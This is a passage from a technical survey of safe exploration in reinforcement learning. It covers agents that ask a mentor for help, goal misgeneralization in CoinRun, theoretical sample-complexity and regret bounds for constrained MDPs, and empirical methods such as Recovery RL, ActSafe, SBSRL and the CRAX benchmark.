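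Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking goes to zero, but they don't give a rate for either. If the probability fell as 1/√t, for example, it would go to zero, but the agent would still ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps, and the expected total would keep growing without limit.

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened and that a program of limited complexity could recognise in the agent's history. If μ is the true environment, the probability that the agent is never the first to cause E is at least

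1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the agent's initial belief in the true environment and c_E depends on how complicated E is. Nobody has to describe E to the agent in advance.

The proof uses a hypothetical environment identical to the real one, except that all rewards become zero forever once E happens. Until E happens, the agent can't distinguish the two by observation, so it can never rule out the hypothetical one. With a high enough β, the agent always includes this environment among those it considers, and the worst-case value of causing E is zero. The agent then either does something else or leaves the decision to the mentor.

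The required β can be extreme. If w(μ) and c_E are both 0.01, a 95% guarantee requires a β of 0.999995. The theorem also applies equally to disasters and harmless novelties, so the mentor has to be the first to do almost anything new. The agent can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. If the mentor flips a fair coin between an action worth 1 and one worth ½, the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.

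No one can run this agent in general, because the calculations are intractable. Cohen and Hutter present it as an ideal that practical methods might approximate.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A more practical trigger for asking is the distance between the agent's current situation and those it has already asked about. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use this trigger in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They assume "local generalization", meaning that using the mentor's action from another situation raises the chance of catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. The agent doesn't need to know L.

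Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with a perfectly safe mentor can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe if it asks for help on a vanishing share of steps. They represent situations as points on a line from 0 to 1 and divide the line into sections. Learning the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and there the agent can only guess between two actions. A wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but over a million steps the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 1 in 80,000 at best.

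The solution is to assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. A standard learning algorithm then proposes an action at each step. The agent takes that action if the mentor chose it in an earlier situation within a set distance of the current one, and otherwise asks the mentor. The algorithm keeps the number of errors small, and the distance limit keeps each error from being very dangerous. Together they bring the agent's *total* risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's towards zero as the number of steps T grows.

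In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to MDPs with traps and no resets, where the agent has to earn reward as well as avoid disaster. Regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds give:

| Agent | Growth in questions | Questions in a million steps |
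|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | (1/(1 − γ))^(1/4) | 32 |
| Cohen and Hutter | probability goes to 0, no rate | unknown |
| Plaut and colleagues, avoiding catastrophe only | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | 100,000 if n = 1; 720,000 if n = 10 |
| Plaut and colleagues, reward in MDPs | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | 32,000 if n = 1; 534,000 if n = 10 |

With ten dimensions, the 2025 agent would need about 10⁴⁴ steps before the bound guaranteed that it asked for help on at most 1% of them. The researchers describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n, the number of dimensions, is large. These are worst-case guarantees, and a real agent might need to ask far less often. PAINT, for example, needed about 1,000 labels in its mug task, but it has no such guarantee.

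The large difference from Kosoy's agent comes mainly from prior knowledge. Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, so one answer from the mentor can eliminate an explanation of the whole environment. With local generalisation, an answer applies only to nearby situations, and the number of neighbourhoods grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with recorded data so that the mentor doesn't have to cover them all.

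### A new danger that looks familiar

Distance thresholds fail if a dangerous situation closely resembles a safe one. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot would normally carry similar risks of cancer. But suppose the risk jumps for any spot over 3 mm, and the agent treats anything within 0.2 mm of an earlier case as familiar. If the mentor has told it that a 3 mm spot needs no treatment, it will leave a 3.1 mm spot untreated without asking.

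A threshold of 0.05 mm would catch this case, but not a spot of 3.04 mm. It would also require four times as many answers to cover the range. If the agent described each spot by five such measurements, it would need about 1,000 times as many.

Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description of the situation would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs only a reliable way to measure how close a new situation is to earlier ones, not the description itself. But they acknowledge that such a measure amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

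The agent's occasional random questions don't solve the problem either. It asks them even in familiar situations, to keep training its learning algorithm, but it still takes its own action at that step, so the mentor's answer can only improve later decisions.

SOOPER has the same weakness. Suppose the cost so far is 6, the true future cost is 30, and the networks in the ensemble predict 3 with almost no disagreement. The estimated total is just over 9, so the agent continues and never uses its fallback. An agent that has stopped exploring is even worse off, because it no longer looks for evidence that it might be wrong.

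A new situation can look familiar to an agent even when the difference is visible. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which had always worked as well as going to the coin during training.

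In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let agents like these ask a supervisor for help and tried several rules for when to ask. Help consistently improved performance, but the rules that relied on the agent's internal state triggered requests only after the agent had made a mistake. This is probably because the internal state didn't represent the coin at all, so the agent couldn't distinguish a level with the coin in a new place from any other. A late request still helps in a game, but it would have come too late if running past the coin had been irreversible.

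In theory, Cohen and Hutter's agent could handle the moved coin. Running past a coin would be unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave that step to its mentor even if the rest of the level looked ordinary. This protection covers only events that show up in the agent's observations. If a rover's sensors can't distinguish thin crust over a hole from solid ground, the rover won't detect that driving onto the crust is a new kind of event.

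More varied training reduces the problem. In the CoinRun experiments, the more often the coin appeared in random places during training, the less often the agents ignored it. This works for differences that designers think to vary. A human supervisor who can interrupt the agent doesn't depend on it to notice anything, but Cohen and Hutter point out that the supervisor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one the supervisor would never have carried out.

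## What theory says safe exploration must cost

An agent that learns from a mentor aims to do about as well as the mentor. A more ambitious aim is to become optimal in any environment without help. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under one further assumption, an agent guaranteed to achieve this will eventually either destroy itself or become unable to destroy itself. Agents with more modest aims and more prior knowledge can explore safely, and theorists have calculated the cost for several settings.

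### Why a fully curious agent finds every trap

An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if

V\*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 with probability 1

in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Here hₜ is everything the agent has seen before step t, V^π is the discounted reward it can expect from then on, and V\* is the most that any policy could expect from the same point. Both values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. As with R-max's guarantee, an agent stuck in a trap can still meet this standard.

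The further assumption, called No Heaven, is that the true environment offers no way to earn close to the maximum reward forever. For the proof, suppose a rover regularly passes a cliff but only ever drives off it five times, surviving each time. Suppose also that a twin environment is identical until a sixth drive, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. The rover observes the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both and never makes the sixth drive. In the twin, it falls short of the optimum by a clear margin every time it passes the cliff, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore drive off the cliff infinitely often, and the same argument applies to anything else it repeatedly has the chance to do.

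If each drive has at least a 1% chance of destroying the rover, its chance of surviving 500 drives is below 0.7%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. Under the theorem, for any event E, the agent with probability 1 either causes E or reaches a point after which E is no longer accessible. E is accessible if recognisable opportunities to cause it keep recurring, each with at least some fixed chance of success. A rover stuck in a harmless crater escapes destruction because it can no longer reach the cliff, and a fence round the cliff would also satisfy the theorem. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without access to E "incapacitated", although they acknowledge that the word doesn't suit a chess program that never had a way to destroy itself.

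The argument depends on the agent considering the twin environment possible. In a finite MDP with fixed probabilities, the sixth drive has the same outcome probabilities as the first five, so R-max can stop after a fixed number of tries, though these may already be enough to wreck it. If there is a limit on how quickly safety can change, an agent can rule out some dangers without trying them at all. Cohen and colleagues chose the broader class of environments because the real world is not a small, fully observable MDP. Their theorem doesn't show that such an agent would come to harm within any particular period.

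An agent can also stop exploring because it expects more reward from not exploring. In an example from the same paper, action 0 always gives a reward of ½. Action 1 either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns a probability of ½ to the second possibility, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying action 1 at the first step has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If action 1 still gives no reward at step 100, the agent's probability that it ever will falls to 1 in 103. Trying it again then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent sticks with action 0. If action 1 would have started giving rewards at step 101, the agent permanently gets ½ less per step than it could have. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given their theorem about the alternative.

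### Why a safe baseline makes exploration cheap

Much better results are possible if the agent starts with a policy that it knows to be safe with room to spare. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) considers an agent that explores without any reward and must then be able to find a near-optimal policy for any reward function it is given. The agent is reset after each episode of H steps. Every policy it runs must keep the expected cost of an episode within a budget d. The known safe policy, called the baseline, has an expected cost of at most d − κ, where κ is its slack.

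The agent can spend this slack on policies that would be too dangerous to run every time. Suppose the budget is 0.1 crashes per episode, the baseline causes 0.02, and an unfamiliar policy causes 0.5. An agent that picks the unfamiliar policy with probability 1/6 and the baseline otherwise has an expected cost of

(5/6)(0.02) + (1/6)(0.5) = 0.1,

which is within the budget. It learns about the unfamiliar policy more slowly than an unrestricted agent would, but it does learn about it.

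The agent has to estimate these costs, so it adds a measure of its uncertainty to each estimate. It runs only the baseline until it has measured the baseline well enough. It then chooses the policy it is most uncertain about among those whose estimated cost plus uncertainty fits the budget. Huang and colleagues construct the measure so that the uncertainty about a mixture is at least the weighted average of the uncertainties about its parts. In the example, the uncertainty about the unfamiliar policy is therefore at most six times the uncertainty about the mixture. Once the agent has little uncertainty left about the mixtures it may run, it has also learned enough about the policies it may not run on their own.

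With S states and A actions, the number of episodes is at most of order

(HS²A / ζ²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²),

where ε is the acceptable loss of reward and ζ is the slack of the safest possible policy. Costs and rewards are scaled so that an episode's total is at most 1. If only the exploration phase has a safety constraint, the comparable bound for unrestricted exploration is HS²A/ε². The baseline's slack hardly matters when ε is much smaller than κ, but ζ always does. With ζ = 0.5, the bound is about four times the unrestricted one. With a budget of 0.1, ζ can't exceed 0.1, and the bound is at least 100 times as large. "Nearly no additional" is therefore accurate only if ζ counts as a constant.

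Like SOOPER, this approach needs resets, because in one episode out of six the agent in the example runs a policy that crashes half the time.

### Earning the right to explore

A similar idea works when the danger is lost income. In *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016), a company wants to test new versions of its website without ever falling more than 10% behind what the current version would have earned. Each round, it chooses one of K new options or a default that earns μ₀ per round on average. After every round, its total expected earnings must be at least 1 − α times what the default would have earned by then.

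With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, each round with the default adds 0.05 to the company's allowance. Trying a worthless option uses up 0.45, so nine rounds with the default pay for one such trial. The algorithm in the paper tries the most promising option whenever a pessimistic estimate of the remaining allowance permits it, and otherwise plays the default. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret over n rounds is at most

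√(nK) + K/(αμ₀).

The first term is the ordinary loss from learning, and the second is the loss added by the constraint. With four new options, the constraint adds 80, while the ordinary loss is 200 after 10,000 rounds and 2,000 after a million, so the constraint's share of the total shrinks over time. If the company tolerates a shortfall of only 1%, the added loss rises to 800. Building up the whole allowance before trying anything new is much worse, because it multiplies the ordinary loss by 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 at the original tolerance.

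Wu and colleagues also prove that any algorithm's worst-case regret must grow at least in proportion to K/(αμ₀), although the constant in their lower bound is only about 1/50. The bound holds even if the company has to meet the constraint only in the last round.

A website has no traps, and good rounds can make up for bad ones. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, however, that in an MDP, returning to the baseline policy may not rebuild the allowance immediately. For example, a rover that has driven into a valley must climb out before its usual route yields any reward.

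### What it costs to find the safety limit

Sometimes the agent has to find each option's safety limit before it can tell which option is best. Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, use the example of a drug trial. A dose a of drug i has an average benefit of aθᵢ and average side effects of aμᵢ, which must not exceed h. The goal is to find the drug with the greatest average benefit at its highest safe dose, h/μᵢ, but θᵢ and μᵢ are both unknown.

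Let rᵢ = θᵢ/μᵢ be the benefit per unit of side effects, r\* the same ratio for the best drug, and Δᵢ = h(r\* − rᵢ) the difference in benefit at the highest safe doses. If both measurements have noise with a variance of 1 and there is no other upper limit on the dose, the expected number of patients is at least

(2/3) · ln(1/(2.4δ)) · Σᵢ (1 + r\*² + rᵢ²) / Δᵢ²,

where the sum runs over all drugs except the best and δ is the allowed probability of choosing the wrong one. The 1 in the numerator is the usual cost of comparing two options. The squared ratios are the cost of locating the safety limit. If the researchers misjudge the side effects at the limit by an amount e, their estimate of the drug's greatest safe benefit is off by about rᵢe.

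If two drugs have h = 1, r\* = 2 and rᵢ = 1.5, their greatest safe benefits are 2 and 1.5. For δ = 0.05, the usual term requires about 6 patients, and the full bound requires 41. If h is instead 10 and the ratios are 0.2 and 0.15, the greatest safe benefits are unchanged, but the bound falls to about 6 because the noise is small compared with the limit. Locating the limit takes many patients only if the measurements are imprecise relative to it.

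The bound applies even to a learner that is allowed to use every safe dose from the first patient, so it doesn't account for working up from a low dose. Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that does start low and almost matches the bound, apart from terms that don't grow as the drugs become harder to tell apart. Starting low adds little because the response is linear, so results at a low dose help predict results at higher ones. Side effects also only increase with the dose, so every dose between the starting dose and the best safe one is safe.

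Learning is easier if only the final choice must be safe. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that can reject an option for whichever reason is easier to prove. In one example, one option is nearly as good as the best but very unsafe, and another is only slightly unsafe but much worse. The learner quickly rejects the first as unsafe and the second as poor. It may have to try the very unsafe option before rejecting it, which an agent that must be safe throughout learning can't do.

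### Nearly safe and exactly safe

For constrained MDPs, a small tolerance makes a large difference. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compare two tasks for a learner with a simulator. In both, the final policy may earn up to ε less than the best permitted policy. In the relaxed task it may also miss the safety limit by ε, while in the strict task it must not miss it at all. The relaxed task needs on the order of

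SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples, the same as learning with no constraint. The strict task needs 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²) times as many, where ζ is again the slack of the safest policy. Vaswani and colleagues prove that this extra factor is unavoidable.

The factor comes from the safety margin the learner must leave. With γ = 0.99 and rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, discounted totals can reach 100. To stay within its budget despite estimation errors, the learner aims for a budget lower by some margin m. It can always meet this lower budget by following the safest policy a fraction m/ζ of the time, which loses at most 100m/ζ in reward. Keeping that loss below ε requires m to be at most εζ/100. The learner must then estimate costs to within m instead of ε, and the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. The resulting factor is (100/ζ)², which is 4 for ζ = 50, 100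 for ζ = 10 and 10,000 for ζ = 1.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026) find the same pattern in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* for an agent that has to learn by acting in episodes of H steps. Their strict task takes H²/ζ² times as many episodes as their relaxed one. The average-reward bound in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also grows as 1/ζ².

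In these papers, "strict" describes the policy the learner returns at the end. Liu and colleagues also limit the total violation during learning, but in their measure, episodes below the budget cancel out episodes above it.

### Regret when every episode must be safe

The algorithm DOPE+ keeps the expected cost of *every* episode within the budget, with high probability. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that its regret over K episodes is at most of order

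H^2.5 · S · √(AK) / κ,

where κ is the slack of a known baseline policy, now on a scale from 0 to H. Any algorithm, even without a constraint, has a worst-case regret of at least order H^1.5 · √(SAK). The safe bound is larger by a factor of H√S/κ. For 100 states and 100 steps, that is 20 if κ = 50 and 1,000 if κ = 1. Part of the difference may reflect the algorithm or the proof and not the problem itself. The best earlier bound grew as H³, which made it ten times as large in this example.

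DOPE+ requires a known safe baseline policy and its cost. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement for problems with several rewards to balance. An agent given a safe policy but not that policy's cost can still avoid all violations. If it is given neither, it has to find a safe policy first, and the total violation stays below a constant however long it learns. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) also keeps the total violation nearly constant, using a safety margin that shrinks over time, but its regret grows as T^(5/6) instead of √T. Over a million episodes, that means 100,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

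When a constraint applies to each step rather than to the total for an episode, whether an action is safe depends on which states it can lead to. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) work out the safe actions backwards from the end of the episode. An action is safe if its average cost is below the threshold and every state it can lead to has a safe action for the next step. The agent has to learn which actions are safe, and they prove that the regret from ruling out the unsafe ones is unavoidable. This regret can be high, for example, when an action leads to a state with no safe action only once in 1,000 tries.

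The constraint can also make learning easier by removing actions with unpredictable results, so that the agent needs less data to compare those that remain. When the reward from every safe policy is completely predictable, regret grows roughly as a power of log K. Zuo and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need a known safe policy and may take unsafe actions while it learns, but its total excess cost grows at most as √K.

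Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) give another guarantee in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which covers the policies an agent only tries out as well as those it adopts. They study agents, such as language models, that learn what is helpful and harmless from people's yes-or-no judgments. Their algorithm tests slightly altered versions of its policy to find out how to improve it. If the initial policy meets the limits on average harm with some slack, then with high probability every version the algorithm runs meets them too.

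The algorithm maximises helpfulness plus a small multiple of the logarithm of the remaining slack. The logarithm falls steeply near the limit, which pushes the policy away from it, and no update may use up more than half of the estimated slack. For a policy with p adjustable parameters, coming within about ε of the best permitted policy takes on the order of

ε⁻⁶ + p³ε⁻⁵ trajectories and ε⁻⁸ + p⁵ε⁻⁷ human judgments.

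When ε is small, halving it multiplies the number of judgments by about 256, compared with a factor of 4 for bounds that grow as 1/ε². The increase is so large because the algorithm divides by the slack, which is only about as large as ε near the limit, so the estimate has to be accurate to about ε². These are upper bounds, so a better algorithm might need fewer judgments.

In a test with a small language model, simulated judgments and only eight adjustable parameters, the researchers estimated that none of the policies the algorithm ran exceeded the limit. The algorithm raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74. A method that meets the limit only on average reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies during training exceeded the limit.

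### Which guarantees hold during learning

| What the guarantee covers | Results |
|---|---|
| Only the final policy or choice | Vaswani and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; Camilleri and colleagues, within a tolerance |
| The total violation during learning | Zuo and colleagues; *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* |
| Everything the agent tries | Huang and colleagues; Yu and colleagues; Chen and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
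| The running total of earnings at every round | Wu and colleagues |

Every method in the last two rows starts with a safe policy, dose or default option. The results of Huang, Yu, Chen and their colleagues limit a policy's average cost or harm, but not its cost or harm in each run.

### Slack and connections on the rover's grid

These results differ in how much slack the agent has and whether it can reach the best policy while staying safe, so they only seem to disagree about how much an agent must give up for safety. Both conditions matter in a small grid example. A rover starts at S, next to a site worth 7 per step, and a site worth 10 per step lies to the east. Each time the rover enters a square marked #, it has a 2% chance of wrecking itself. The designers allow at most a 1% chance per move. The square marked o is firm, but the rover hasn't learned that yet.

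```
Open                   Closed

.   .   o   .   .      .   .   #   .   .
S   7   #   .   10     S   7   #   .   10
.   .   #   .   .      .   .   #   .   .
```

On the open grid, the rover can stand next to o and take readings of its firmness, each with a noise of 1. Suppose the true firmness exceeds the safety limit by m, and the rover enters once its average reading is at least two standard errors above the limit. This typically takes about 4/m² readings. If m = 0.2, the rover takes 100 readings and forgoes 700 in reward from the nearer site. Ignoring travel time, the better site makes up for this in about 233 steps. If m = 0.02, the rover needs 10,000 readings and over 23,000 steps to recover the loss. If m = 0, the square is still just safe enough, but no number of readings will reliably confirm it, so the loss becomes permanent.

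On the closed grid, every route to the better site crosses a forbidden square, so the final gap of 3 per step is permanent, even if the rover's regret is zero. Neither a faster learning algorithm nor more data would close it. An asymptotically optimal agent would keep crossing anyway, with a 13% chance of surviving the first 100 crossings.

The answer changes if the designers limit the average risk per episode instead of the risk per move. If they allow an average of 0.01 wrecks per episode and the baseline stays safely in the west, the rover can cross once in half of its episodes. Its average loss then falls from 3 per step to about 1.5, but a rover is occasionally wrecked.

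## What experiments measure as the cost

The rover's losses on the grid were easy to calculate because the map showed how much reward the best permitted policy would earn. Experimenters rarely know that amount, so they compare the safe agent with another agent they can run. The same result can count as a loss or a gain depending on which agent they choose.

Suppose a safe agent earns a reward of 60 per episode after training. Its starting policy earns 40, an unconstrained agent earns 100 by driving through hazards, and the best policy within the safety limit would earn 70. The safe agent earns 40% less than the unconstrained agent and 14% less than the best safe policy, but 50% more than its starting policy.

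The safety limit accounts for 30 of the 40 points between the safe and unconstrained agents, because it rules out some high-reward behaviour. The other 10 are lost because the algorithm hasn't found the best safe policy, and a better algorithm could recover only those. The starting policy is the natural comparison for someone who already has a working controller. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* makes keeping up with that policy the safety requirement.

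When an agent improves also matters. If one agent's reward per episode rises from 40 to 60 after 100 of 1,000 episodes, and another's does so only after 900, both finish at 60, but their averages over the run are 58 and 42.

### Safety Gym and a penalty that adjusts itself

To make such comparisons easier, Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of environments for agents that have to respect safety constraints during training (OpenAI, *Safety Gym*, 2019). In a typical task, a simulated robot has to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas (*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The environment returns reward and cost separately, so researchers can report both.

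One of the methods Ray and colleagues tested, PPO-Lagrangian, is still a common baseline. PPO is a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The Lagrangian version maximises

J_r(π) − λ · J_c(π)

and adjusts the penalty weight λ as it learns:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)),

where η sets the speed of adjustment. With a budget of d = 25, an average cost of 100 raises λ and an average cost of 10 lowers it. Designers no longer have to guess the right penalty, but λ rises only after the agent has exceeded its budget. Violations are therefore part of how the method learns.

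In Ray and colleagues' tests, constrained agents earned less reward when meeting the cost limits. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a successor to those tests with more tasks, and a 2026 benchmark discussed below measures the loss of reward on similar tasks.

### Handing over to a recovery policy

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divided the work between two policies, much as Leave No Trace does. The task policy pursues reward and ignores safety. A neural network called a safety critic estimates the risk of each action it proposes:

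Q_risk(s, a) = E[ Σ γ_riskᵗ cₜ ],

where cₜ is 1 if the agent breaks the safety limit at step t, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. If the estimate is above a threshold, a recovery policy trained to minimise Q_risk acts instead. It only has to reach a nearby safe state, whereas a reset policy has to go all the way back to the start.

With γ_risk = 0.8, discounting shrinks a certain collision ten steps ahead to a risk of only 0.11.

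If the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy takes over and turns away, the task policy learns nothing about its own proposal from a record of the turn. The program therefore stores the outcome under the proposed action. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recordings of violations. For the navigation tasks, the researchers collected these by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle. For a task where a robot arm had to pull out a block without toplling its neighbours, they supplied 20,000 recorded steps, although 1,000 were enough for good performance. Without this initial training, the method did much worse. The reported totals leave out the violations in the recordings, so they understate how many the whole process needed.

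Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1).

Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in six simulated tasks. It scored about three times as high on a real surgical robot, which used camera images to guide its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. The robot test had only three runs per method.

The ratio of successes to violations, with one added to each count, doesn't show how many successes an agent gave up for safety. An agent with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, and so does one with 9 successes and no violations. On the block task, the separate counts show that Recovery RL had more successes and fewer violations than any other method, including the unconstrained agent. A violation ended the episode, so avoiding one gave the agent more time to practise.

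This result depended on a recovery policy that planned with a learned model, and a version without planning did much worse. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened, which suggests that the critic often detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't escape it. The researchers suggest that the agent could call a person at that point.

### A critic that overestimates danger

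A safety critic can be wrong about actions the agent has rarely tried. To make the critic more cautious, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds a training term that raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. The critic then tends to overestimate the risk of unfamiliar actions.

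The agent draws actions from its policy until one has an estimated risk of at most

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V),

where χ is the permitted rate of failures per episode and V is the rate in the previous round of training. If no action passes after 100 draws, it takes the least risky one. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and V = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If V rises above χ, the threshold becomes negative and no action can pass.

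The researchers tested the method on five simulated tasks, including a robot arm pushing a block without toppling it and a four-legged robot walking without falling. It failed far less often during training than the other methods tested and earned similar or higher reward, even compared with unconstrained learning. As in Recovery RL, a failure ended the episode. The results come from four runs per task.

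Lowering the limit χ reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with χ = 0, there were quite a few failures at first because the critic's early predictions had large errors. Failure rates fell below their limits only after about 500 episodes, or 250,000 steps. Failures during that period are acceptable in a simulator, but they might wreck a real walking robot.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove that if χ shrinks over time, the total number of failures in T steps grows at most in proportion to √(SAT), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states, 4 actions and a million steps, this is 20,000, ignoring constants. Failures become rarer, but the bound still allows many of them.

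### ActSafe and the price of assuming the worst

ActSafe is designed to respect the limit from the first episode. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, have the agent learn a model of its environment and keep track of the model's uncertainty. The agent may use a policy π only if

max_f J_c(π, f) ≤ d,

where f ranges over all models that are still plausible. Suppose the budget is 25 and three plausible models predict costs of 10, 18 and 27. The average is about 18, but ActSafe rejects the policy because of the 27.

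For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores reward and chooses the permitted policy that leads through the most uncertain situations. The data rule out some models, so more policies are permitted. The agent then maximises reward. Under assumptions like those behind SOOPER, As and colleagues prove that every episode meets the expected-cost budget with high probability, and that the final policy is close to the best one that safe expansion can reach. The required number of exploratory episodes grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

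In two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during ten episodes of exploration. A version that used the average model and an explorer with no safety limit both incurred safety costs, but both ended with a higher reward than ActSafe. The comparison with the average-model version is an unusually clean measurement of the reward lost to pessimism, because nothing else differs between the two.

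For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks and let the agent warm up for 200,000 steps with no safety requirement. These steps made up less than 5% of its data, but a real robot would need supervision or a safe place to practise during them. After the warm-up, ActSafe earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier method, but had much lower safety costs.

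In three further tasks, the agent received a reward only when it succeeded. ActSafe earned far more than a version that pursued reward from the start, and it exceeded the cost limit only once. Both versions had the safety limit, so the gain came from exploring uncertain situations.

### Checking each policy on sampled models

Finding the worst of all plausible models is usually impossible, so ActSafe approximates it. Vignola and colleagues argue that such methods tighten their constraints too much and that their exploration bonuses need careful tuning. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M random models f₁, …, f_M and solves

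maximise J_r(π, μ)

subject to J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every m, and J_σ(π, μ) ≥ d_σ.

Here μ is the average model and J_σ is the expected total uncertainty the agent encounters during the episode. The first constraint requires the policy to stay within budget, with a margin Δ, in every sampled model. The guarantee holds if at least one of these models is close to the real environment, and Δ covers the remaining difference.

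The second constraint makes the agent explore only when it would otherwise learn too little. If d_σ = 5 and the policy with the highest predicted reward encounters an uncertainty of 8, the agent follows that policy. If the uncertainty is 2, the agent has to choose a more informative policy. Exploration ends when no safe policy is informative enough. ActSafe instead gives up reward for a preset number of episodes, even if it could have learned just as much while pursuing reward.

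The safety proof requires at least 24,000 models when the allowed failure probability is 5%, there are two state variables and the norm bound is B = 3. Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in their experiments with Gaussian processes and 5 in those with neural networks. Most of the Gaussian-process experiments also used a faster sampling method that the proof does not cover.

With those 30 models, SBSRL stayed within its limits on the pendulum and cart tasks and came close to the best possible reward. On the pendulum, it reached a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that spent the first three or five episodes only exploring.

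When ActSafe and SBSRL used the same number of models, SBSRL could stay safe with smaller margins than ActSafe requires. This supports the criticism that ActSafe is too conservative, at least on two small tasks with five runs each. It doesn't show that the larger margins are unnecessary in general, because they guard against model errors that these tasks may not have tested.

The neural-network version of SBSRL ran on five larger simulated tasks, 25 times each. The runs started from five separately trained policies, so the results don't depend on a single starting policy. SBSRL stayed within its cost limits throughout and earned more reward than the other safe methods tested, including SOOPER. MBPO, a similar learner without the safety precautions, exceeded the limits in some tasks.

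SBSRL was tested on hardware in much the same race-car task as SOOPER, with only three runs. It started with 25,000 steps, about seven minutes of driving, recorded from a safe but mediocre policy. The cost was the energy lost in collisions, and the budget allowed light contact with the tyres, so the test did not require avoiding every collision. Over 75 further episodes, SBSRL improved on the recorded policy and kept the average cost within budget. A version that relied on the average prediction had higher costs.

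ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL have several authors in common, so independent teams would need to repeat these comparisons to show that the advantages don't depend on how one group sets up its experiments.

### What the limit costs and what the algorithm costs

For methods that train with penalties, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger comparison. It tests seven constrained methods and unconstrained PPO on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each result averages ten runs of 500 million steps, and a policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. None of the methods learns a model of the environment, so the benchmark doesn't test ActSafe or SBSRL.

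The table gives final reward as a percentage of unconstrained PPO's. "Best safe" is the constrained method with the highest reward among those within budget, and it can differ between cases.

| Task | Easy: PPO-Lagrangian | Easy: best safe | Hard: PPO-Lagrangian | Hard: best safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to goals past hazards | 94% | 94% | 27% | 218% |
| Push a block past hazards | 41% | 100% | 12% | 82% |
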